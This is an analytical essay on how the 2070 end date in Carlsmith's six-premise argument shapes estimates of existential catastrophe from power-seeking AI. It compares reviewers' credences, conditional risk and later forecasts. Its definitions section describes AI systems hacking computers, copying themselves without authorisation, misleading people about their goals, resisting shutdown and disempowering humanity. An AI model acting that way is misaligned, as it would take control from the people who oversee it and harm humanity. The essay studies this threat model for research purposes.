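# How the Choice of End Date Changes Estimates of Risk from Power-Seeking AI

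## The six-premise argument and why it stops at 2070

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that people build AI systems more capable than themselves, and that these systems acquire power in pursuit of unintended goals, causing humanity to permanently lose control of its future. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom set out early versions of this worry in 2008 and 2012. In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, released a long report that broke the argument for it into six premises, assigned each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. Both critics and supporters still work from this version. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls it a leading formulation and argues against it.

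The 5% estimate covers only catastrophes that happen by 2070, so one in 2071 would not count. Writers call an end year like 2070 a cutoff date or a time horizon. Elsewhere in AI research, "time horizon" refers instead to the length of the tasks a system can complete.

### The basic terms

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent what the system would gain from power over people and its surroundings. Such a system could work out about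 as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the Go board.

Carlsmith deliberately set the bar for an APS system lower than it may sound. The system doesn't have to match humans at everything, and it can consist of many smaller programs that plan only in combination. He warned that some systems above the bar might pose little threat even in aggregate, and that readers should remember this when choosing their own probabilities.

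A system's behavior is misaligned when its designers did not intend it and the cause is a problem with the system's objectives. If a trading program loses money because it misjudged a stock, its behavior is not misaligned, because it was trying to do what its designers wanted. Misaligned behavior can be harmful without threatening the species. Carlsmith's example is an AI in charge of an electrical grid that, during certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should supply. Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behavior in which a system actively tries to gain or keep power. Examples include hacking into more computers, making unauthorized copies of itself, misleading people about its goals, and resisting shutdown.

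The main reason to expect such behavior is instrumental convergence. Power helps with almost any objective, so a planner with problematic objectives will usually have an incentive to seek it, and strategic awareness lets the planner notice this. Thorstad disputes this step. Money is useful for most people's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The argument therefore requires AI systems that would pursue power even if it meant disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems on power-seeking establish this.

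Disempowerment here means that nearly all humans permanently lose power over their future. A single AI system might cause this, or many competing systems might. Carlsmith compares the position of chimpanzees today, who are disempowered even though no single person or institution rules the world. Adapting a definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, he defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths human civilization could realistically take. In a March 2022 talk for Harvard Effective Altruism, he described it more simply as an event that could destroy the entire future and everything the human species might do with it. Extinction would qualify, and so might a future in which people survive without power.

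### The premises and the multiplication

Carlsmith assigned each premise a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The table below paraphrases each premise, labels it with Thorstad's short name, and gives Carlsmith's 2021 credence. The last column shows the running product of the credences.

| By 2070: | Credence, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility: it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
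| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways after deployment are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking: some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways, with high impact (together, more than $1 trillion in damage) | 65% | 13.5% |
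| 5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence after the first is conditional on the premises before it. The 40% in the fifth row is therefore Carlsmith's probability that AI would disempower humanity in a world where APS systems are feasible, strong incentives favor building them, safe ones are much harder to make than dangerous but attractive ones, and some have already done a trillion dollars of damage. He thought such a world would be in dire shape but might still recover, since a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far from the loss of everything.

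Because each figure takes the earlier premises for granted, their product is the probability that all six hold:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which suits a paper that examines them separately, but multiplying their probabilities requires the conditional form. Permanent disempowerment is more likely if power-seeking happens on a huge scale, so multiplying the unconditional probabilities of the two would give too low a result.

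Carlsmith based his credence in the first premise on forecasts of AI progress available in early 2021. A model by Ajeya Cotra, also for Open Philanthropy, gave a more than 65% chance of "transformative" AI by 2070. The forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 54% chance of parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040. AI experts surveyed a few years earlier gave median answers for 2066 that ranged from 3% to more than 50%, depending on how the question described full automation. Carlsmith's doubt about incentives came mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness are less useful than they seem, so that collections of specialized programs perform most tasks. On alignment difficulty, he was unsure how hard it would be to remove the tendency to seek power and how often a dangerous system would look good enough to deploy. For the fourth premise, he expected smaller failures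 to come first as warnings, so damage would reach a trillion dollars only if people failed to respond adequately.

He asked readers to treat all of this as tentative. Multiplying low-end probabilities for the premises gave about 1%, and multiplying high-end ones gave about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient. Rohin Shah put his own numbers into the same argument in the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, and later about 4%, also by 2070.

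The product is also a rough lower bound, because systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power too, and people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes that do not center on misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI gives the wrong people too much power.

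### What the date governs

In Carlsmith's list, the words "By 2070" stand on their own line above all six premises, so the deadline applies to the catastrophe as well as the technology. Readers can easily apply it only to the first premise, which is about technology and rests on forecasts that give years. That reading makes the claim weaker, because it would include a catastrophe at any later date as long as APS systems became feasible by 2070.

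Suppose that APS systems become feasible in 2060, companies deploy them widely in 2065, misaligned systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage in 2068, and humans permanently lose power in 2075. The first four premises can all be true in this scenario. The fifth is false because humans lose power five years after the 2070 cutoff, even though everything the argument warns of happens.

The arrival date is when building APS systems first becomes possible and affordable. Premise 1 is true if the arrival date falls before the cutoff date, even by a month. The events in the later premises must then happen in the time left before the cutoff.

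An appendix to the 2021 report supports the stricter reading, because the 2070 date applies to the whole list of premises in every version of the argument. In one version, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also rewrote it in positive form, so that each premise states that some step toward catastrophe will not happen, to check whether the framing had affected his numbers. The positive versions give a probability of about 95% of avoiding catastrophe before 2070, so quoting that figure as the chance that humanity comes through the development of advanced AI unharmed changes its meaning.

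### Why 2070

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or at least their children, should live to see whether the claims come true. An undated prediction that AI will disempower humanity can't be proven wrong while humans remain in charge, because its defender can always say it hasn't happened yet. A cutoff date makes the prediction testable and places the danger within the lifetimes of people readers already care about. Carlsmith's closing point in 2021 was that "we (or our children)" might live to see humanity lose power.

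This is a good reason to choose some date within a lifetime or two, but it only weakly supports 2070 in particular, since 2065 or 2080 would serve the purpose about as well. The mechanism of the argument doesn't depend on the year either, because power would be no less useful to a misaligned planner after 2070.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his main arguments do not require any particular period. He wrote that his numbers were for 2070 specifically, and that later dates, or conditioning on the development of sufficiently advanced systems, would raise them. A later date gives every step in the argument more time, and the probability for 2100 cannot be lower than for 2070, because any catastrophe that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Conditioning on advanced systems means assuming they have been built, which removes the first premise's uncertainty about whether they will be built in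 time.

### The 2022 update and the shorter version

In a note added to the report in May 2022, Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had gone up since April 2021 and that he now put the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%. He did not change the cutoff date. The note gives no new credences for the six premises, so readers cannot tell from it whether he had come to expect APS systems sooner, to think them more dangerous, or both. Raising the first premise from 65% to certainty and leaving the other five alone would bring the product only to about 8%. Under the 2021 structure, earlier arrival could therefore explain the increase only if it also raised some of the later credences.

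Carlsmith (2023) announced a version less than half as long in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on March 22, 2023. It was published in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. The chapter keeps the 2070 end date. Thorstad takes the six premises directly from the chapter and introduces them as claims about what will happen by 2070.

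The conclusion of the shorter version, however, uses Carlsmith's lifetime as the cutoff instead of 2070. In the passage he quoted when announcing that version, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that powerful AI agents will become feasible "within my lifetime", and he puts the risk that he will live to see the human species permanently disempowered at greater than 10%. That figure matches the one in the 2022 note, but the two estimates cover the same period only for someone who expects to die around 2070. A reader who adopts the lifetime wording may therefore be adopting a different cutoff. The new wording does fit Carlsmith's original reason for choosing a date, which was about what people now alive would see.

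### Questions the date raises

The objections that Thorstad lists show why the end date matters when comparing estimates. Some critics doubt that by 2070 anyone will be able to build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity. Others, including Thorstad, doubt the case for thinking that such systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale. Either doubt could lower a person's estimate to 1%. But someone who expects the technology to arrive in 2090 may still expect a catastrophe then, whereas rejecting the argument from instrumental convergence is a reason to be reassured about later dates too.

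Carlsmith's 5% and the later 10% both combine doubt about when APS systems will arrive with doubt about how dangerous they will be, and neither total shows how much comes from each. Both exclude the risk from 2071 onward, however large it is. The 40% for disempowerment might also change with a different cutoff date. If governments held back APS systems for twenty years, the probability of catastrophe by 2070 would fall, but that wouldn't show whether catastrophe had become less likely overall or had only been delayed.

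## Separating when the systems arrive from how dangerous they are

Dividing Carlsmith's total of about 5.1% by his 65% for the first premise takes out the doubt about arrival and leaves about 7.9%. That is his conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that APS systems have arrived. Multiplying the other five premises gives the same number:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079

Two readers who accept those five credences agree about how dangerous the systems are, but their totals can differ by a factor of ten if they disagree about when the systems will arrive. A reader who is certain they will arrive by 2070 should put the total at 7.9%, while one who gives that a 10% chance should put it at 0.8%.

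Treating the result of this division, 7.9%, as a measure of danger requires two assumptions, which are easier to see in a formula that includes the years.

### A formula for risk by a given date

Carlsmith estimated the risk for a single end year and wrote no general formula. The one below is a reconstruction. It splits the risk by a cutoff date T into three quantities:

R(T) = Σ a(t) × d(t) × L(T − t), where the sum runs over every arrival year t up to T

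- a(t) is the probability that APS systems arrive in year t. A person's timelines are the whole set of these probabilities.
- d(t) is the probability that an arrival in year t ever ends in existential catastrophe, however long that takes.
- L(T − t) is the share of those catastrophes that have happened within the T − t years between arrival and the cutoff.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the systems first arrive in 2050, an 8% chance that an arrival in that year ever leads to catastrophe, and that half of such catastrophes happen within 20 years of arrival. The year 2050 then contributes 0.10 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, to the risk by 2070. Repeating this for every other year up to 2070 and adding the results gives the total risk by 2070. The results can be added because the systems can first arrive in only one year.

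The two assumptions simplify this a great deal. One is that d is constant, so an arrival in 2030 is exactly as dangerous as an arrival in 2065. The other is that there is no lag between arrival and catastrophe, so L always equals 1. With both in place, d comes out of the sum, and what remains inside is the total probability of arrival by the cutoff, which is premise 1:

R(2070) = d × (probability of arrival by 2070) = 7.9% × 65% ≈ 5.1%

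Under these assumptions, the risk estimate doesn't depend on when before 2070 the systems arrive. One forecaster might put the whole 65% probability of arrival in the 2030s and another might put it in the 2060s. If both accept Carlsmith's probabilities for the other premises, both get 5.1%, even though they expect the danger about a generation apart.

Even without the assumptions, the 7.9% is the probability of catastrophe by 2070 given arrival by 2070, because the deadline applies to every premise. But someone who asks how dangerous the systems are usually wants to know how likely their arrival is to lead to catastrophe at any time. The 7.9% equals that probability only if d is constant and the lag is zero. Otherwise it is an average over different arrival years, and it excludes catastrophes after 2070.

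### Thirteen estimates with arrival divided out

Twelve people who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy gave credences for the premises and let Carlsmith publish them. This count excludes the superforecasters who answered nearly the same questions in 2023. Four of the reviewers are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and Thorstad, the critic of the instrumental convergence argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares have all worked on AI or on forecasting it, and Soares was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other two stayed anonymous. Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team, and Anonymous 2 is an academic computer scientist.

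Wallace and Anonymous 1 both put the overall risk by 2070 at 2%. Wallace's estimate was low because he gave APS systems only a 10% chance of arriving by then. His remaining credences were 80% for incentives, 30% for alignment difficulty, 95% for high-impact power-seeking and 75% for disempowerment, which multiply to about 17%. Anonymous 1, an engineer, thought arrival by 2070 was 90% likely and was optimistic almost entirely because of the fourth premise. This reviewer expected early warnings and corrections to prevent large failures, and so gave power-seeking that does a trillion dollars of damage a 10% chance. Anonymous 1's credences for the premises after arrival multiply to about 2.5%.

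Wallace and Anonymous 1 have the same headline number but differ by a factor of seven on how dangerous the systems would be. Good news about safety techniques should matter a lot to Wallace and little to Anonymous 1, who already expects things to go well. News that APS systems are close should matter a lot to Anonymous 1 and little to Wallace.

The table applies the same division to everyone and lists them from highest to lowest conditional risk. Where a reviewer gave probabilities for the later premises, the conditional risk is their product.

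| Reviewer | Arrival by 2070 | Overall risk by 2070, as stated | Conditional risk | Rank by overall risk | Rank by conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | >77% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 57% | 2 | 2 |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% | 3 | 3 |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 17% (no figure for premise 6) | 8 (tie) | 4 |
| Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 15% | 4 | 5 |
| Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% | 5 | 6 |
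| Carlsmith | 65% | 5% | 7.9% | 6 | 7 |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 7 | 8 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2% | 2.5% | 8 (tie) | 9 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 10 | 10 |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 11 | 11 |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | <0.001% | <0.001% | 12 | 12 |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% | 13 | 13 |

Wallace's risk estimate is lower than Carlsmith's, Nanda's and Levinstein's in the overall column but higher than all three in the conditional column. Everyone else stays in the same order, dropping a place only where Wallace passes them.

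Most of the disagreement in this group is about how dangerous the systems are. Carlsmith, Lifland and Nanda all gave the systems a 65% chance of arriving by 2070, but their total risk estimates range from 5% to 30%. Levinstein and Thorstad both gave a 75% chance, but their total risk estimates are 12% and 0.00002%.

Timing does explain some of the smaller gaps. Anonymous 1's total is about four times Aschenbrenner's, but their conditional risks are similar, at 2.5% and 2.1%. Nearly all of the difference in their totals arises because Anonymous 1 expects APS systems by 2070 and Aschenbrenner doesn't. Excluding Thorstad and Anonymous 2, whose figures are tiny, the highest total is about 190 times the lowest, while the highest conditional risk is about 67 times the lowest.

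### How far to trust the conditional column

Wallace left premise 6 blank, so his 17% in the table is the probability of disempowerment, whether or not that would be an existential catastrophe. Without premise 6, the estimates for the others are 16.9% for Levinstein, 14.1% for Nanda and 8.3% for Carlsmith. Wallace's estimate is still the highest of the four, but it is almost the same as Levinstein's. For his estimate of existential catastrophe to stay above Levinstein's, Wallace would need a credence of at least 89% in premise 6, or over 46% to stay above Carlsmith's.

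Some of the overall figures differ from the product of the premises. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but he stated 65%. He explained in a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where Carlsmith posted the reviews, that his real view was more pessimistic than the product because of the multiple-stage fallacy. This is the worry that splitting a claim into many steps lowers its estimated probability, since people hesitate to assign any single step a number close to 100%. Dividing Kokotajlo's stated 65% by his 77% for arrival gives a conditional risk of 84% instead of 57%, though he ranks second with either figure.

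Garfinkel reacted similarly to his own result, writing in the same discussion that the 0.4% surprised him and that he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. With his 30% for arrival, a 2% total would mean a conditional risk of almost 7%, five times the figure in the table and close to Carlsmith's. Dividing out premise 1 leaves any bias in the estimates for the later premises fully present in the conditional risk.

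Another difficulty, which Carlsmith raised in discussing multi-step arguments, is that people may find it hard to suppose the earlier premises true and adjust their later answers accordingly. This should most affect people who think the systems are unlikely to arrive. Anonymous 1 thought APS systems were likely by 2070 and could describe the danger in a world much like the one they expected, whereas Wallace had to describe a world he thought had a one in ten chance of existing. His 17% may still be a considered view, but it depends more on imagining a world he didn't expect.

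Finally, reviewers may have had different events in mind when they estimated the chance of arrival. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) replaced APS systems with his own concept, AI that can reason long and deeply enough to reach technologies such as self-replicating nanomachines. Carlsmith called one version of this a "pretty demanding conception". Anonymous 2, who was more than 99% sure of arrival, had reservations about the APS definition.

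A stricter definition of arrival lowers the probability of arrival and raises the conditional risk, but it doesn't change the total. For example, someone whose total is 2% might give arrival 80% and have a conditional risk of 2.5% if arrival means any system that meets the APS definition. If arrival means a system strong enough to threaten humanity, the same person, with the same expectations, might give it 40% and have a conditional risk of 5%. The estimates in the conditional column are therefore comparable only to the extent that reviewers applied the definition in the same way. In particular, Soares's 90% applies to more capable systems than Carlsmith's 7.9% does.

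### What the reviewers wrote about dates

Soares rejected Carlsmith's 5% as much too low, and he also had shorter timelines. He argued that the gap between AI in 1970 and AI in 2021 was plausibly larger than the remaining gap, and that experts could no longer name specific technical hurdles as they once had with image recognition and Go. Carlsmith replied that a field can make good progress for fifty years and still be less than halfway to its goal, and gave human brain emulation as a possible example.

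Their disagreement about timelines explains little of the difference between their totals. If Soares had accepted Carlsmith's 65% for arrival and kept his other estimates, his total would have fallen from 77% to 59%. If Carlsmith had accepted Soares's 85%, his total would have risen from 5.1% to 6.7%. These results support Carlsmith's suggestion in the exchange that debating timelines was probably not the best use of their time.

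Soares wrote that most of his probability of survival came from having more time than he expected. His 77% estimate of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 leaves 23 percentage points for no such catastrophe. In 15 of those points the systems haven't arrived by then, and in the other 8 they have arrived without causing one. Carlsmith's estimate leaves 95 points, 35 with no arrival and 60 in which the systems exist by 2070 and no existential catastrophe has followed. No arrival accounts for 90 of Wallace's 98 points but only 10 of Anonymous 1's 98.

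This breakdown slightly weakens an objection that Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, raised in comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the 2021 forum post in which Carlsmith announced his report. Bensinger pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which he thought was far too high. More than a third of that 95% is doubt that the systems will arrive in time. Carlsmith was 92% confident that there would be no such disaster if they did arrive, which is still a confident forecast about systems nobody had yet built.

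Bensinger gave a conditional estimate with no date. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at more than 95% if the first AI systems able to match top human thinkers in at least two unrelated hard sciences were about as opaque as the leading models of 2020, and if nothing had already overturned the world order. He added that he had no overall probability that felt as stable. An overall probability would also require him to forecast when such systems would arrive.

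Kokotajlo's exchange with Carlsmith under the published reviews shows how much the apparent size of a timing dispute depends on the cutoff. By 2070 they were close, at 77% and 65% for arrival. By 2030 Kokotajlo put the chance of APS systems at 50%, and Carlsmith's was about 20%. Suppose that both had accepted Carlsmith's 7.9% conditional risk, with no lag:

| Cutoff | Risk with Carlsmith's timelines | Risk with Kokotajlo's timelines | Ratio |
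|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.6% | 4.0% | 2.5 |
| 2070 | 5.1% | 6.1% | 1.2 |

Kokotajlo thought the difference between 20% and 50% was small for making decisions. Carlsmith thought it could well matter, especially to anyone who believes the risk is much higher if the systems arrive soon. An estimate for 2070 hides most of this dispute, because both expected that if the systems arrived in the next half century, they had a fair chance of arriving well before the end of it.

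Some reviewers' timelines also affected their answers about danger. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave APS systems a 25% chance of arriving by 2070, substantially lower than his probability for human-level AI in general. He expected capable but less agentic systems to come first, perhaps much earlier. He called his longer timelines for APS systems "an important part of my optimism" about alignment, because people would by then have more experience and better tools, including other AI systems that could help align the dangerous ones or fight them. Carlsmith agreed that such help would be valuable but doubted that it would be enough, because systems with planning and strategic awareness could well be better than narrower ones at the tasks that bring power.

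Aschenbrenner's credence in alignment difficulty was nonetheless 40%, the same as Carlsmith's. He gave lower figures than Carlsmith for disempowerment (20% instead of 40%) and catastrophe (50% instead of 95%). His case for the lower disempowerment figure relies on the world already being full of other advanced AI when APS systems arrive, and the long interval he expected before then supports that. So his 2.1% conditional risk still partly reflects his view about timing. Soares's 90% does too, so neither of them held d constant. When Carlsmith asked how his numbers would change if AGI came after 2070, Soares answered that he would give humanity much better odds.

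### How far timelines alone can move an estimate

If the conditional risk stays fixed, a change in timelines can raise the total risk no higher than the figure in the conditional column, which it would reach if arrival were certain. News about AI progress alone could therefore raise Wallace's total from 2% to 17%, but Carlsmith's only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Anonymous 1's would barely move.

The reviewers' arrival figures are several years old, most of them from 2021. A reader who now considers arrival by 2070 close to certain can replace them all with 100% and read the conditional column as each reviewer's updated total. The estimates would still range from 90% down to a few hundred-thousandths of a percent, so nearly all of the disagreement would remain even if the reviewers agreed completely about arrival.

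A higher probability that the systems arrive by the end date cannot by itself explain Carlsmith's 2022 revision to above 10%. Even if arrival were certain, his 2021 figures would give only between 9% and 10%, including the percentage point or two he would have added for scenarios outside the premises. His estimate of the risk conditional on arrival must therefore have risen too.

Timelines alone could have carried the estimate past 10% in one narrow case. Most of the scenarios outside the premises also need APS systems to exist. Carlsmith told Bensinger that the premises most likely to fail in a world where catastrophe still happened were those about incentives and alignment difficulty. Certainty about arrival would therefore also raise the one or two points added for these scenarios, to between 1.5 and 3, and the estimate could reach at most 9.4% to 11%. If he counted the full two points,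 Carlsmith would still have had to become more than 91% confident of arrival by 2070 to pass 10%. With fewer than about 1.4 points, even certainty would not have been enough. He published nothing to suggest that he became so confident, and a more modest change in timelines would leave the estimate well short of 10%.

How much his view of the danger changed depends on how much of the increase came from timelines. The comparable conditional risk in 2021, with the other scenarios included, was between 9.4% and 11%. A total of exactly 10% in 2022 would require:

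| Arrival by 2070 | Conditional risk needed for a 10% total |
|---|---|
| 65% (no change from 2021) | 15.4% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 11.1% |

Since Carlsmith wrote "above 10%", these are minimums. If the probability of arrival is 80%, which would already be a large revision, the conditional risk must have risen by at least an eighth, and perhaps by a third or more. His high-end credences give a total risk of 40%, the top of his range. Even if the systems were certain to arrive, that total would require a conditional risk of 40%, five times his central figure.

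This test also works on other people's estimates, including those with different end dates. In his replies to Bensinger, Carlsmith mentioned that Toby Ord had put the existential risk from AI at 10% by 2100. Whatever Ord's timelines were, that figure implies a conditional risk of at least 10%, because a catastrophe caused by the systems cannot be more likely overall than it is once they have arrived. Ord must therefore have thought the systems more dangerous than Carlsmith's six premises implied in 2021, unless he was counting kinds of AI catastrophe that Carlsmith left out. The later end date cannot explain the difference alone, because if d stays constant at Carlsmith's 7.9%, the total is below 10% for every end date.

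A low total risk estimate doesn't show that the systems would pose little danger, because a small enough chance that they arrive by the end date keeps the total low however dangerous they would be.

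## Risk that falls after the date

Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes any catastrophe after 2070, and he acknowledged this. He wrote that he would feel a lot less worried, "at least for the next half-century", if he learned that one of his premises was false.

A question can leave out later risk without harm as long as people remember its end date. Treating later risk as zero implies that power-seeking AI stops being a danger at the end of 2070, which nobody defends. People do this implicitly when they repeat "5%" without the year, or when they compare the 5% with an estimate that runs to 2100 or has no end date and attribute the whole difference to a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

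### Comparing estimates that have different dates

In the comments under Carlsmith's 2021 forum post, Bensinger predicted that most AI safety researchers would put the risk above 10%. He tested this in May 2021 by sending two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question, which had no end date, was how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%.

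A commenter then summed up the debate by putting Carlsmith, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours and a 2008 survey, among others, at about 3%, and AI safety researchers at about 30%. The commenter explained the gap by saying that low numbers protect people's reputations, that worried people choose to work on safety, and that deep learning had raised concern. None of these explanations involved end dates, though Carlsmith's estimate ran to 2070, the 2008 survey's ran to 2100, and the 80,000 Hours estimate covered the next hundred years.

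Carlsmith had already noticed the mismatch. In his reply, he pointed out that Bensinger's prediction covered catastrophes at any time, including after 2070. He also gave a date for each public estimate he cited, or noted that it had none. Another commenter, who kept a database of such estimates, compared Bensinger's results with about fifteen earlier figures and pointed out Carlsmith's 2070 cutoff. The commenter suggested that some earlier forecasters might have given low numbers because they thought advanced AI was unlikely to arrive before their end date, but doubted that this could explain so large a gap.

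For Carlsmith, at least, that doubt was reasonable, since even his conditional risk of 7.9% is far below 30%.

The Forecasting Research Institute made a more careful comparison when it wrote up a tournament it had run in 2022. Its participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. A table in the write-up places the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100 beside several outside estimates:

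| Estimate | End date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2100 | 3% |
| Carlsmith | 2070 | 5% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey | 2100 | 5% |
| Ord | 2120 | 10% |

Each outside estimate is listed with its year, and the footnotes include warnings that dates and definitions differ. According to the footnote on Ord, his figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's. Carlsmith had cited the same 10% estimate from Ord with an end date of 2100, so one number has circulated with two end dates twenty years apart.

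The estimates also differ in what they count. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, while Carlsmith's 5% includes futures in which billions of people survive but are disempowered. Still, extending Carlsmith's estimate to 2100 could only raise it and widen the gap between him and the superforecasters. It could also show that he was more worried than the 2008 respondents, whose estimate was also 5%.

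### How much the cutoff leaves out

A cutoff at 2070 excludes any catastrophe that happens later, whether APS systems arrive before or after that date.

The risk from late arrivals is easy to bound if the conditional risk stays the same for every arrival date:

Risk from arrivals after 2070 ≤ conditional risk × (1 − probability of arrival by 2070)

With Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, a 2070 end date omits at most 7.9% × 35%, or about 2.8 percentage points of risk. This is a maximum because it assumes that systems not built by 2070 will be built eventually. If half of the 35% is the chance that nobody ever builds them, the omitted risk is 1.4 points.

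| Arrival by 2070 | Risk the estimate counts | Most it can omit from late arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 7.1 points |
| 50% | 4.0% | 4.0 points |
| 65% (Carlsmith, 2021) | 5.1% | 2.8 points |
| 80% | 6.3% | 1.6 points |
| 90% | 7.1% | 0.8 points |
| 95% | 7.5% | 0.4 points |

An estimate that ends in 2070 can omit part of the open-ended risk, which is the probability that the catastrophe ever happens. The largest share it can omit equals the probability that the systems haven't arrived by 2070. That share is 35% for Carlsmith and 5% for someone who is 95% sure the systems will arrive by then, however dangerous either thinks the systems are. In percentage points, the omission also grows with the conditional risk.

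The end date affects Wallace's estimate most. He gives a 10% chance of arrival by that date and a conditional risk of about 17%, so late arrivals could add up to 15 points to his 2%. Anyone who quotes the 2% as his view of the total risk may therefore understate it by a factor of eight. For Anonymous 1, whose estimate was also 2%, late arrivals add at most a quarter of a point.

Catastrophes that happen after 2070 but follow an arrival before then are harder to bound, because Carlsmith gave no figure for the lag between arrival and catastrophe. Suppose that half of the catastrophes happen within 20 years of arrival, half of the remainder within the next 20, and so on. An estimate that stops at 2070 would then include only 29% of the eventual catastrophes from a 2060 arrival and 75% of those from a 2030 arrival, so earlier arrival shrinks this omission too but doesn't eliminate it.

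### The omission under 2026 timelines

Many forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than Carlsmith did in 2021. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median answer was 2033, and the latest was 2045, 25 years before Carlsmith's cutoff. The organizers invited people who already worked on these risks, so the group probably leans toward early dates.

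Automating most jobs is a different milestone from the arrival of APS systems. Collections of specialized programs might do it without the planning or strategic awareness that Carlsmith's definition requires. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* warns against applying forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly to his first premise. Its example is a system that matches humans at every task requiring less than a minute of thought but might have almost none of the capabilities that make APS systems dangerous. An APS system could also arrive well before 90% of jobs are automated, because it needs neither a body nor general competence. Those jobs include physical work, and several summit respondents said they gave later dates because of the wait for robots.

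If all this justifies a 95% credence in arrival by 2070, the risk omitted by leaving out later arrivals is at most 0.4 points, a seventh of its size in 2021. But that omission depends on the chance of arrival after 2070, and a median arrival date is weak evidence of that chance. If the systems had the same chance of arriving each year, given that they hadn't already arrived, a median of 2045 would leave a 20% chance of arrival after 2070, and a median of 2033 would leave about 1%.

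Some forecasters take both very early and very late dates seriously. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published forecasts for artificial superintelligence by Kokotajlo and Lifland, both of whom had reviewed Carlsmith's report. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195, while Lifland gave 10% by 2028 and 90% by 2165. Both therefore left at least a 10% chance that superintelligence comes after 2070 or never. The first APS systems should arrive before superintelligence, so their chance of not arriving by 2070 is presumably lower. If it were 10%, a 2070 end date could omit 0.8 points of risk at Carlsmith's conditional risk of 7.9%. At the 46% implied by Lifland's review, it could omit 4.6 points, about as much as Carlsmith's whole 2021 estimate.

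The omission is also still large for people with long timelines. Many AI researchers had long timelines when 2,778 of them answered a survey in fall 2023. The middle half of the researchers' dates for a 50% chance of full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120, so at least a quarter of the dates fell in the next century or later. If someone thinks APS systems will probably arrive after 2070, their estimate of the risk by 2070 may omit more risk than it counts. However, full automation is a much higher bar than Carlsmith's APS systems, and the survey is three years old.

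### Reaching 2070 without becoming safe

An existential catastrophe in 2080 would destroy nearly as much of the future as one in 2060. Nick Bostrom's deliberately modest scenario has a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, and the twenty years between the two dates are 0.000002% of that time. Someone who worries about existential catastrophe because of what all future people would lose therefore has almost no reason to count a catastrophe in 2060 and ignore one in 2080.

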